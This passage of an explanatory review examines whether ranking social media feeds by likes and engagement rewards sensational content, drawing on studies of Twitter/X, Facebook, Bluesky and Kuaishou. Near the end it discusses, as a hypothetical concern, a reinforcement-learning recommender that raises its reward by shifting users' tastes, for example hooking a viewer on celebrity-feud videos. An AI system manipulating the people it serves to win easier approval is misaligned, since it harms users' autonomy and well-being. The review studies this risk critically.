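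The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and rate books. They trained a language model on the histories of 85,238 users to choose two books out of four for each reader. Without a campaign, the model was at least partly right for 98.8% of test users, but it often passed over little-known authors in favour of popular ones. For example, 15 test users had chosen a book by Edwidge Danticat, but when the alternatives were by popular authors, the model recommended it to only one of them.

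In the simulated campaign, 80% of the users interested in the most popular books each added one of ten target books to their shelves and interacted with other work by the target authors. After retraining, the model recommended Danticat's book to 14 of the 15 readers. All ten authors gained, and overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2%.

A real campaign is unlikely to recruit four out of five mainstream readers. The researchers expect that smaller campaigns would also work, but they did not test any. With four out of five taking part, the model may simply have learned that the ten books were popular. It might then recommend them to people who don't want them, and the accuracy test would rarely detect this because it mostly offered readers other books.

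A recommender can't easily distinguish such a campaign from fraud, since in both cases people approve of things for reasons other than liking them. Fedorova and colleagues suggest using their model to study bots as well. The GitHub detector looks for accounts that approve of the same items at around the same time, and volunteers who agree to support ten little-known authors in the same month do this too.

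## Does ranking by approval reward sensational content?

The complaint that social media rewards outrage combines two claims. One is that sensational posts, which provoke strong emotions such as anger, fear or disgust, draw more reactions than calm ones. The other is that ranking by those reactions shows people more sensational posts than they would otherwise see. The first can be true without the second. If people react to angry posts because they chose to follow angry accounts, an unranked feed would be full of angry posts too. People may also hide or report sensational posts more often than calm ones, which can lower the sensational posts in the ranking.

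Because engagement isn't always approval, evidence that people reply to infuriating posts says little about a ranking based on likes.

### Which posts draw more reactions?

The best-known evidence comes from studying moral-emotional words, which express a feeling and a moral judgment at once. *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter* (Hendrix, 2021) gives "fight" and "war" as examples. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) counted such words in hundreds of thousands of tweets. They found that each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets, a pattern they called moral contagion.

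Burton, Cruz and Hahn, in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (2021), doubted that this kind of data could support the claim. They built a deliberately absurd model that predicted retweets from how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet, and found that the moral contagion model performed no better.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded with a larger test in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They repeated the original analysis on 849,266 new messages, using methods they had committed to in advance, and found a 15% increase in shares per moral-emotional word. They then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and estimated an increase of about 13%, with a plausible range of 6% to 20%. At that rate, a post that would otherwise get 100 shares would get about 128 if it contained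 two moral-emotional words, compared with 144 on the 2017 estimate.

The pattern clearly holds beyond the first dataset, but the data are still correlational, and people may use moral-emotional words mostly about subjects that would spread anyway. The effect also depends on the subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that moral-emotional language spread widely on Chinese social media when a controversy centred on individuals, but that the effect weakened or reversed when the controversy concerned governance. All of this evidence is about sharing, and people share posts to condemn them as well as to endorse them.

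Hostility toward political opponents shows a larger effect. In 2021, Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the other side raised the odds of a share by 67%. Such words also strongly predicted "angry" reactions on Facebook, while words about the author's own side predicted "love" reactions. Many of the angry reactions probably expressed agreement with an attack on the other side. This is consistent with the experiments by D'Ignazi and colleagues, in which people with extreme views were more likely than others to like or share what they clicked on.

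However, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, though political posts drew more than other posts. The study recorded what 1,256 Americans saw and did on X. Hostile posts may have shown no advantage because X had already selected the posts it expected each person to react to. A moderate post has to be unusually appealing to get into such a feed, so comparing posts within the feed could hide a difference that exists among posts in general.

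Experiments that remove hostile posts avoid some of these problems. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) singles out a field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues as causal evidence that toxic content increases engagement. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. These users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements, and their own posts became less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity makes people curious. Someone may open a thread to see what an argument is about without approving of anything in it, so these results are better evidence about viewing time than about likes.

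In their preprint, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes when they hid hostile posts. The Decoder, reporting on the later results, writes that people with fewer hostile posts in their feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. Any effect on likes is small.

Likes may matter more by influencing what authors post. William Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users for a 2021 study and found that those who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later. In a simulated network where the researchers controlled the feedback, participants learned to choose outraged posts when those posts earned more likes and shares.

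This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' study of news comments, in which upvotes barely changed what commenters wrote next. But that study measured the overall quality of comments, and an author can become angrier without writing noticeably better or worse. Most reactions on Twitter probably also come from followers who share the author's politics, so authors may learn something more specific from them than from the votes of a news site's mixed audience.

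### Does ranking show people more of it?

Testing the second claim requires separating what an algorithm adds from what users chose. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this for Twitter. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that copied and hid the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological feed reflects people's choices about whom to follow, but not Twitter's predictions.

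Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the author's hostility toward political opponents and how the tweet changed their view of each side. The table shows the ranked feed's average rating minus the chronological feed's, in standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary).

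| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
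| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. A difference of 0.06 would give 52%, close to the 50% expected if the feeds were equally angry.

Readers felt more of all four emotions the survey covered, including happiness, when they saw the ranked feed, and anger increased the most. The ranking therefore seems to favour strong feeling in general. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked feed would make readers happier and less angry, because Twitter chose its algorithms partly by whether users came back. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets themselves, and its judgments showed the same overall pattern.

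At about that time, Twitter's algorithm was predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The result is strong evidence that engagement ranking amplified anger, but it doesn't show whether ranking by likes alone would have done so.

The chronological comparison doesn't rule out one defence of the algorithm, that people might want to see the angriest tweets from the accounts they follow, because they can only choose whole accounts. To check this, the researchers built a third feed from each person's stated preferences. A tweet scored 1 if the person said they wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, with ties broken at random.

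The stated-preference feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but mainly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents. It showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side than Twitter's ranking did, but about as many on the other side. Its effect on readers' views of either side did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's ranking.

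The side effect might be smaller on a real platform. There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so participants may have had few civil tweets from the other side to approve of. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the ranking greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

The study covers one short period, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The algorithm also affects the chronological feed, which the study uses as a baseline, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them and authors may have learned to write what it rewards. Both would make the chronological feed more like the ranked one, so the study may understate the algorithm's total effect.

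A later and much longer experiment, led by William Brady, randomly assigned feeds on Bluesky during the eight weeks around the 2024 American presidential election (Northwestern University, 2026). According to notes on the study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, it divided 2,000 Democrats and Republicans among a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed that imitated those of major platforms, and a feed that gave less weight to politically extreme users.

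The engagement-based feed amplified toxic political content and emotional, moralising posts about political groups. The third feed reduced that amplification without making people's overall experience worse. These findings from a different network support the Twitter result, although the researchers had to design their own imitation of a commercial algorithm, which again used a mixture of reactions.

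However, X's ranking did not boost political posts the most in 2023. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that hundreds of American users would see in the ranked and chronological feeds.

| Source of the post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
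| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |

Activists gained about 6 percentage points and entertainers about 9, while news organisations lost more than half of their share. A reader who switched to the ranked feed would have seen more arguments, jokes and celebrities, and much less reporting. Some of the entertainment may have been sensational too, but the categories don't show this.

### Do replies do more harm than likes?

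*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how likes and replies differ. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users completed a survey of 19 basic values, such as humility, tolerance and hedonism. The researchers scored the posts in each person's feeds on the same values. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, but the ranking was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values.

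The team's own account, *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* (Fast Company Middle East), traces this to replies. Most reactions were likes, and people engaged with plenty of posts that matched their values. Replies were rarer and often went to posts that clashed with those values. The algorithm learned most strongly from replies, so it showed people more of the kind of content they argued with. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) makes the broader claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which is misleading because the mismatch was in replies.

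404 Media reports that replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. But if the rest had all been likes, and X had used its August 2026 weights (5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like), replies would have contributed about 42% of the total score. The weights at the time of the study may have been different.

This suggests that ranking by likes alone would have matched people's values better. But the study was observational, so it can't rule out other reasons why X favoured these posts. A post can also clash with someone's values without being sensational, as when a pacifist dislikes a respectful post about a military parade. The algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

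The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The team attributes this to Democrats objecting more often to the posts they reply to. Ziv Epstein, the lead researcher, told 404 Media that X might also have more right-wing content.

Like and comment counts suggest that X's ranking in 2023 did not particularly favor posts that started arguments. In data from Gauthier and colleagues, posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes and 722 comments, compared with 2,781 and 145 in the chronological feed, or about five comments per hundred likes in both. But a few enormous posts heavily affect these averages. The counts also reflect the public's reaction, and a particular user may still argue with a post that most people like.

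X says it has since fixed the problem. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote in response to the study that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, and that the company had known angry replies led to people seeing more of it. He wrote that a month earlier X had given the predictor "a 15x boost" for posts by friends, and he said this had cut ragebait by roughly 90%.

The change could reduce ragebait without any penalty on angry posts. If replies to friends count for much more, friends' posts move up and strangers' provocative posts move down. But the size of the boost is unclear. In X's published code, the reply weight for mutual followers is 15 points above the usual weight but only 4 times as large, so Bier may have been describing it loosely. He also didn't say how X measured ragebait, and no outside researcher appears to have checked the result.

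### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook had run into a similar problem several years earlier. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. He presented the change as good for people's well-being, because research had linked talking with friends to better outcomes than passive viewing. The company was also worried that users were commenting and posting less.

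The details became public in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. They showed how many points Facebook gave to each kind of interaction:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the two people were. A substantial comment from a friend was worth thirty of that friend's likes, whether it congratulated the author on a new baby or called the author a liar.

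According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers soon warned that publishers and political parties were shifting toward outrage and sensationalism because such posts spread further. One Polish party told Facebook that the change had led it to make 80% of its posts negative, up from half. Data scientists also reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

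Facebook staff proposed several remedies, including removing the extra weight the algorithm gave to posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Facebook did this for political and health content, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend it more widely if that meant a material loss of the interactions the company was trying to increase. Facebook replied to the Journal that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

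The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had, from 2017, counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall.

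These documents are valuable because they describe experiments that outsiders could not run. But Haugen and the journalists chose which ones to reveal, and a political party has an obvious motive to blame an algorithm for its own negative campaigning. The last finding is the strongest because Facebook changed one signal and saw an improvement. It also concerns a signal that Facebook could not safely treat as approval. The like had the lowest weight in the 2018 formula, and the warnings were mostly about comments, reshares and anger.

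### Do these feeds change political attitudes?

A feed can be full of hostile posts without making its readers more hostile. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram. One of these, the switch to a chronological feed, reduced the time people spent on both platforms and changed the political content they saw, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Other experiments removed most reshares, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or hid political advertisements. Stray, Baker and colleagues describe their effects on political attitudes as robustly null.

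These experiments were large, so a sizeable effect on their participants is unlikely. But they can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, because participants still saw posts by authors who were writing for the old ranking. If that ranking had made the Polish party's campaign more negative, as the party said, its influence on authors would have reached both the experimental and control groups.

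Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

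*Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that the experiment took place in the summer of 2024, in the weeks after Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden withdrew from the race. The extension made no changes for three days, then spent a week moving hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and adding more hostile posts to others'. Participants rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100 before and after.

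| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth toward the other party | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Change in anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Each change is relative to a control group with an unaltered feed. The researchers note that Americans' feelings toward the other party normally cool by about two degrees in three years. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in short surveys within the feed but not in the survey afterwards. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers the researchers hoped for.

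Oddly, a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% reduction. The added posts all matched the participant's own politics, which may have made them more persuasive. The estimates are also imprecise. The true gain in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, and the true loss from 0.2 to 4.8. But Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five other rankings for six months (covered in a later section) and found a similarly small reduction in polarization, so the direction of the effect is fairly well supported.

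Gauthier and colleagues tested X's actual algorithm instead of a modified one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the study, 24% had been using the chronological feed and the rest had been using the ranked one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

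Neither change affected affective polarization. Turning the algorithm on did move people's political opinions in a conservative direction, however. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, the people who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable
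- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to people following accounts the algorithm shows them and continuing to follow them after it is turned off. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The switchers' chronological feeds also contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts, so switching back would not have undone the change.

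This could explain why Meta's experiment, which only turned algorithms off, found no effect. But the 24% had chosen to avoid the ranked feed and may have differed in other ways. They were somewhat older and more educated. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not adjust for personality. The people who opted out may have been the ones most affected by an algorithm they were not used to.

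The conservative shift is also only weak evidence that sensational content changes minds. X's ranking promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, and the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The experiment can't separate the effect of a post's tone from the effect of its politics, so calm conservative posts might have produced the same shift. The ranking's conservative tilt could also explain why the feeds in the 2024 study clashed so much more with Democrats' values.

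The results on polarization are easier to reconcile. A chronological feed still contains hostile posts from accounts that people follow, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all hostile posts, whatever their source. Even that produced a change of only about two degrees out of a hundred. Demoting hostile posts would therefore probably reduce hostility between parties more than abandoning ranking would, but the measured benefit to each reader would be small.

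## Do likes show what people want on reflection?

People sometimes approve of things they don't want more of. Meta reports that some Facebook users like a post and then ask to see fewer posts like it. The like is part of their revealed preference (what their behaviour suggests they want), while the request is a stated preference (what they say they want). Neither is quite the same as what they would value on reflection.

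Vendrov and Nixon argue in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that large recommenders maximise numbers that are easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent, and that these correlate only weakly with what users care about. They treat this as an example of the AI alignment problem, which is how to make a system pursue what people actually want. The weak correlation matters because a feed picks the few highest-scoring posts out of thousands rather than picking at random.

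### What happens at the top of the list

Suppose each of 1,000 posts has a value v, its worth to readers on reflection, and an amount of bait b, meaning anything that attracts likes without adding value. The two are independent, and both follow bell curves with a mean of 0. Value has a standard deviation of 1, and a post's likes equal v + b.

A platform that could measure v would pick a post with an expected value of 3.24, the average maximum of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution. If it can measure only likes, the expected value of its pick depends on how much bait varies between posts.

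| How the platform picks one post | Expected value | Expected bait |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| By value | 3.24 | 0 |
| By likes, if bait varies as much as value | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| By likes, if bait has three times the standard deviation | 1.02 | 9.22 |

In the last row, likes have a standard deviation of √(1 + 9), or 3.16, so the winning post has a score of 3.24 × 3.16, or about 10.25. Value accounts for a tenth of the variance in likes, so on average it accounts for a tenth of the winner's score.

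This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Picking the highest-scoring posts favours those whose likes overstate their value, even if every author wrote in good faith. Authors who notice which posts score highest can then make the problem worse by adding more bait.

Choosing the most-liked post is still better than choosing at random here, but only because bait is independent of value. If bait and value had a correlation of −0.5 in the last case, the most-liked post would have an expected value of about −0.6, which is worse than a random post's.

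According to Cunningham and colleagues, an internal Facebook analysis in 2020 found that users were less likely than average to call posts with very high reach "good for the world", and more likely to call them "bad for the world". The pattern was strongest in the top 1% or 2%. But a post can be bad for the world and still please its readers, and reach depends on more than likes.

### Chips, salad and session length

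In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has eaten almost a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. In their model, a platform makes the same mistake even though its only goal is its users' well-being.

The model divides each user into an impulsive self ("system 1") and a considered self ("system 2"), and counts only the considered self's preferences as real. The user sees one post at a time. With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive self and the user moves straight on to the next. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. After each post, the considered self remains interested in the feed with probability q.

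While the interest lasts, each post is worth v̄ on average, compared with W for spending the time elsewhere. After that, posts are worth nothing, and the user loses W on each one until the impulsive self lets go. This gives two formulas:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the considered self wanted, and the second covers the extra posts. If the net benefit would be negative, the considered self doesn't open the app. The table uses invented figures, with v̄ = 2 and W = 1.

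| Feed | q | p | Average session, in posts | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds considered interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that records only session length can't tell the second feed from the third. If it keeps making the feed harder to put down, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why the people who delete their accounts are often the heaviest users.

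Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", and it isn't always harmful. If raising p from 0 to 1 also raised v̄ steadily from 2 to 3, the user's benefit would grow from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, and would fall to zero only at about p = 0.9. Engagement can also mislead when users aren't impulsive, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. But where nothing is very moreish and all content has similar value, engagement is a nearly ideal guide. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill.

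The model measures engagement by session length, so it applies only loosely to likes. Someone can mindlessly watch fifty videos without liking any of them. But liking a video takes so little thought that people may often do it on impulse.

The sudden departure depends on users correctly predicting how much a visit will benefit them. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep returning to a feed that makes them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and some were happier. Finding that people were no less happy is consistent with a feed whose net benefit is close to zero, but finding that some were happier suggests that some users misjudge the benefit of their visits.

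The model also assumes that posts are independent and that users' tastes don't change. It puts what people want on reflection ahead of what they want on impulse, which is a moral judgment rather than a finding. Someone who planned to watch a lecture after a bad day at work but laughed at dog videos instead may have been right to abandon the plan.

Some company experiments fit the idea that content can hold people in the short run and drive them away later. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed some quality terms from the rankings of certain users, most importantly the terms that penalized clickbait and ad-filled pages. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered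 after three months. Users may have been in conflict with themselves, or they may just have grown bored with clickbait.

### What platforms learn by asking

A platform can check for such conflicts by asking users about particular posts. These surveys usually go to a random sample, whereas likes come from whoever chooses to give them. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

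Negative feedback can help as well. Facebook users give it only about 0.5% as often as positive reactions. But when the company used clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict dislikes, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

Facebook now uses surveys to rank Reels, its short videos. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that randomly chosen viewers rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale. Before the change, recommendations matched users' true interests only 48.3% of the time by Meta's measure, according to Social Media Today. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) claims that the new model shows people more niche, high-quality videos and increases engagement, retention and satisfaction. But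 the survey still measures interest, so a compulsive gambler could truthfully give a betting video five out of five even if, on reflection, they would rather not see it.

The Chinese video company Kuaishou asks some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Li, He and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company, report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those lead to a click. Kuaishou therefore gets an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000. To keep clicks and viewing time from outweighing the answers, the team trained a separate part of the model on the answers and used it to correct the main ranking. They say that this improved satisfaction in live tests.

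Li and colleagues also found that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying, and less than usual with those they called unsatisfying, so behaviour and satisfaction mostly agreed for individual videos. But the satisfaction question can appear after only seven seconds of viewing, which is too early for much reflection, and people may say they are satisfied with a video they later regret watching.

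Survey answers also depend on the wording. Participants in the workshop that led to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues had often seen different results for "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" On five-point scales, people rarely chose anything below four, so YouTube offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" in one survey. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey partly reflected what the company already wanted to demote.

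### Young adults and the news

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) compared young Americans' behavior with their stated preferences. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers judged quality mainly by how reliable the source was.

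The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. This result can't be used to estimate how common such a gap between coins and engagement is, because the researchers excluded four people for not having one. The test for a gap was also easy to meet, since it only required engaging with a kind of low-quality post to which the person gave at most one coin. Spreading ten coins evenly over eight posts would leave at least six posts with one coin each, so even someone who wanted all eight equally could easily qualify.

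In interviews, participants built a news feed from 15 posts for one of three imaginary users: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. The feeds they built resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random feeds did. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a goal, and only five mentioned entertainment. One participant called the engagement ranking a "war zone", and most were more satisfied with their own feeds than with that ranking.

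Kim and colleagues' feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, whereas Milli and colleagues' stated-preference feeds left out many posts by readers' political opponents. One possible reason is that Kim and colleagues asked people to choose for someone else. They did this to discourage participants from trying to look good, but people may recommend a more balanced mix of news to a stranger than they would choose for themselves.

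Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, one of them reasoning that a company would want to keep people on its site. The other two wanted their feeds to be educational but didn't know which sources were reliable. What people say they value doesn't help a ranking much if they can't recognise it in a post.

### How far should a platform trust what people say?

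In the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, an engineer who works on Netflix's recommender argues on practical grounds against relying on stated preferences. Subscribers may say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. Few rate anything, and most ignore customisation tools because each app is a tiny part of their day. The engineer asks what it would mean if following stated preferences made more people cancel. It could mean that they never really wanted Netflix, or that they had described the person they hoped to be.

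Having few survey answers also leads to poor predictions. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) notes that survey data are sparse and that the people who respond may differ from those who don't. At the platform mentioned earlier, predictions had a correlation of only 0.2 with real answers, so ranking by them could select much worse posts than ranking by likes. In the example with 1,000 posts, the top-scoring post's expected value is 3.24 times the correlation between score and value. A score with a correlation of 0.2 would therefore select a post with an expected value of only 0.65, compared with 1.02 for likes in the worse case.

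Combining the two would do better than either. If their errors were independent, the best mixture of likes and predicted answers would find a post worth about 1.18. A weak survey signal is therefore a useful addition to likes but a poor replacement for them. (The comparison is a little unfair to surveys, because real answers are noisy and a prediction may track value better than it tracks the answers.)

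### Can a recommender change what people want?

So far we have assumed that users' tastes are fixed and that the platform has to discover them. A recommender could also raise its score by changing users so that they approve more easily. Suppose Tom likes 20% of the jazz videos he sees and 10% of the videos about celebrity feuds, but after ten feud videos he is hooked and likes 60% of the ones that follow. Showing him 100 jazz videos would earn about 20 likes, while showing him 100 feud videos would earn about 55.

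A system that maximises only the next like would show Tom jazz, but one that maximises likes over the whole period would get more of them by showing him feuds. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the rewards its actions earn over time, can be used to maximise likes over the longer period. In the discussion of Vendrov and Nixon's essay, one commenter argues that recommenders trained this way can carry out complex new sequences of actions towards a goal. Another replies that most such systems are better understood as repeating what has worked before.

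Repetition might be enough, because a system that had shown feuds to thousands of people could learn that doing so increases its reward, without any plan to change those people. A company could also produce the same effect by testing versions of a simple ranking over several months and keeping whichever gets the most activity.

Surveys may not reveal the problem, because once Tom is hooked he may sincerely say that he wants more feuds. But not every change of taste is bad. A service that slowly taught him to enjoy opera would also earn more likes later, and he might be grateful. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to ask whether Tom would have agreed to the change beforehand, and whether he still endorses it when he knows how it happened.

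There is some evidence that feeds change people. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm changed some users' political opinions and the accounts they followed. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite research by Allcott and colleagues suggesting that habit formation plays a major part in overuse. But neither finding shows that a recommender changed people because doing so made their approval easier to win.

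Ranking changes seem unlikely to have large effects on general attitudes within a few months. Cunningham and colleagues report that such changes typically move measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations in one to six months. A change of 0.05 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" ranking and found no difference in well-being between people who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

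Such surveys don't measure tastes in content, so these results are less reassuring about those. Tom could become hooked on feuds without any change in his politics or life satisfaction. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, since a 1% change overall could be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Like Meta's election experiments, these experiments can't detect any change that reaches everyone through what authors post.

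### Is aligning recommenders worth the effort?

Vendrov and Nixon, writing for effective altruists, define an aligned recommender partly as one that gives users what they would want if they had more information and more time to think. Such a system might, for example, ask people each month how they would like to divide their time between news, sport and education, and adjust the feed to match.

Their estimate of the benefit starts with the 2.4 billion hours a day that people spend on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, which is about 100 million years of human time per year. If better recommendations made that time 1% better, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life a year. The 1% is an assumption, and Vendrov says he has very low confidence that the essay's numbers mean anything.

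The essay's main argument is that aligning recommenders would help with more powerful AI. Recommenders already serve billions of users, face constant attempts at manipulation and must learn complicated wishes from limited feedback, so researchers could test ideas on them quickly. Vendrov and Nixon guess that aligning recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the wider alignment problem. They also warn that success could create false confidence in AI, and that a system able to reduce anger could also be used to increase it. Suppressing anger might also hide justified protest, such as the reaction to the failed planning for Hurricane Katrina.

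The essay originally also blamed recommenders for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. A commenter named Rohin objected that two of the four links supporting this were news articles, a third was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and the fourth was about phones in general. In October 2021 the authors added a note conceding that the evidence for these harms was "quite weak and speculative", but said their main argument didn't depend on these claims.

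Rohin thought the argument did need a proven problem. If nobody knows what is wrong with recommenders, he argued, a change is about as likely to do harm as good, and outsiders have no obvious advantage over the companies' own staff. He also argued that people who want to make advanced AI safe should work on that directly. Someone in the discussion replied that some changes, such as ranking by users' considered judgment, would probably help even if current systems cause no particular harm.

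The later evidence partly addresses Rohin's argument. Twitter's amplification of angry posts, which Milli and colleagues measured, is a specific fault that designers can try to fix. But one of his hypothetical cases still applies to any platform that ranks by considered judgment. If the people who answer its surveys disapprove of mindless fun, the system may take it away from everyone else, including people who want only that.

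## Is majority preference the right target?

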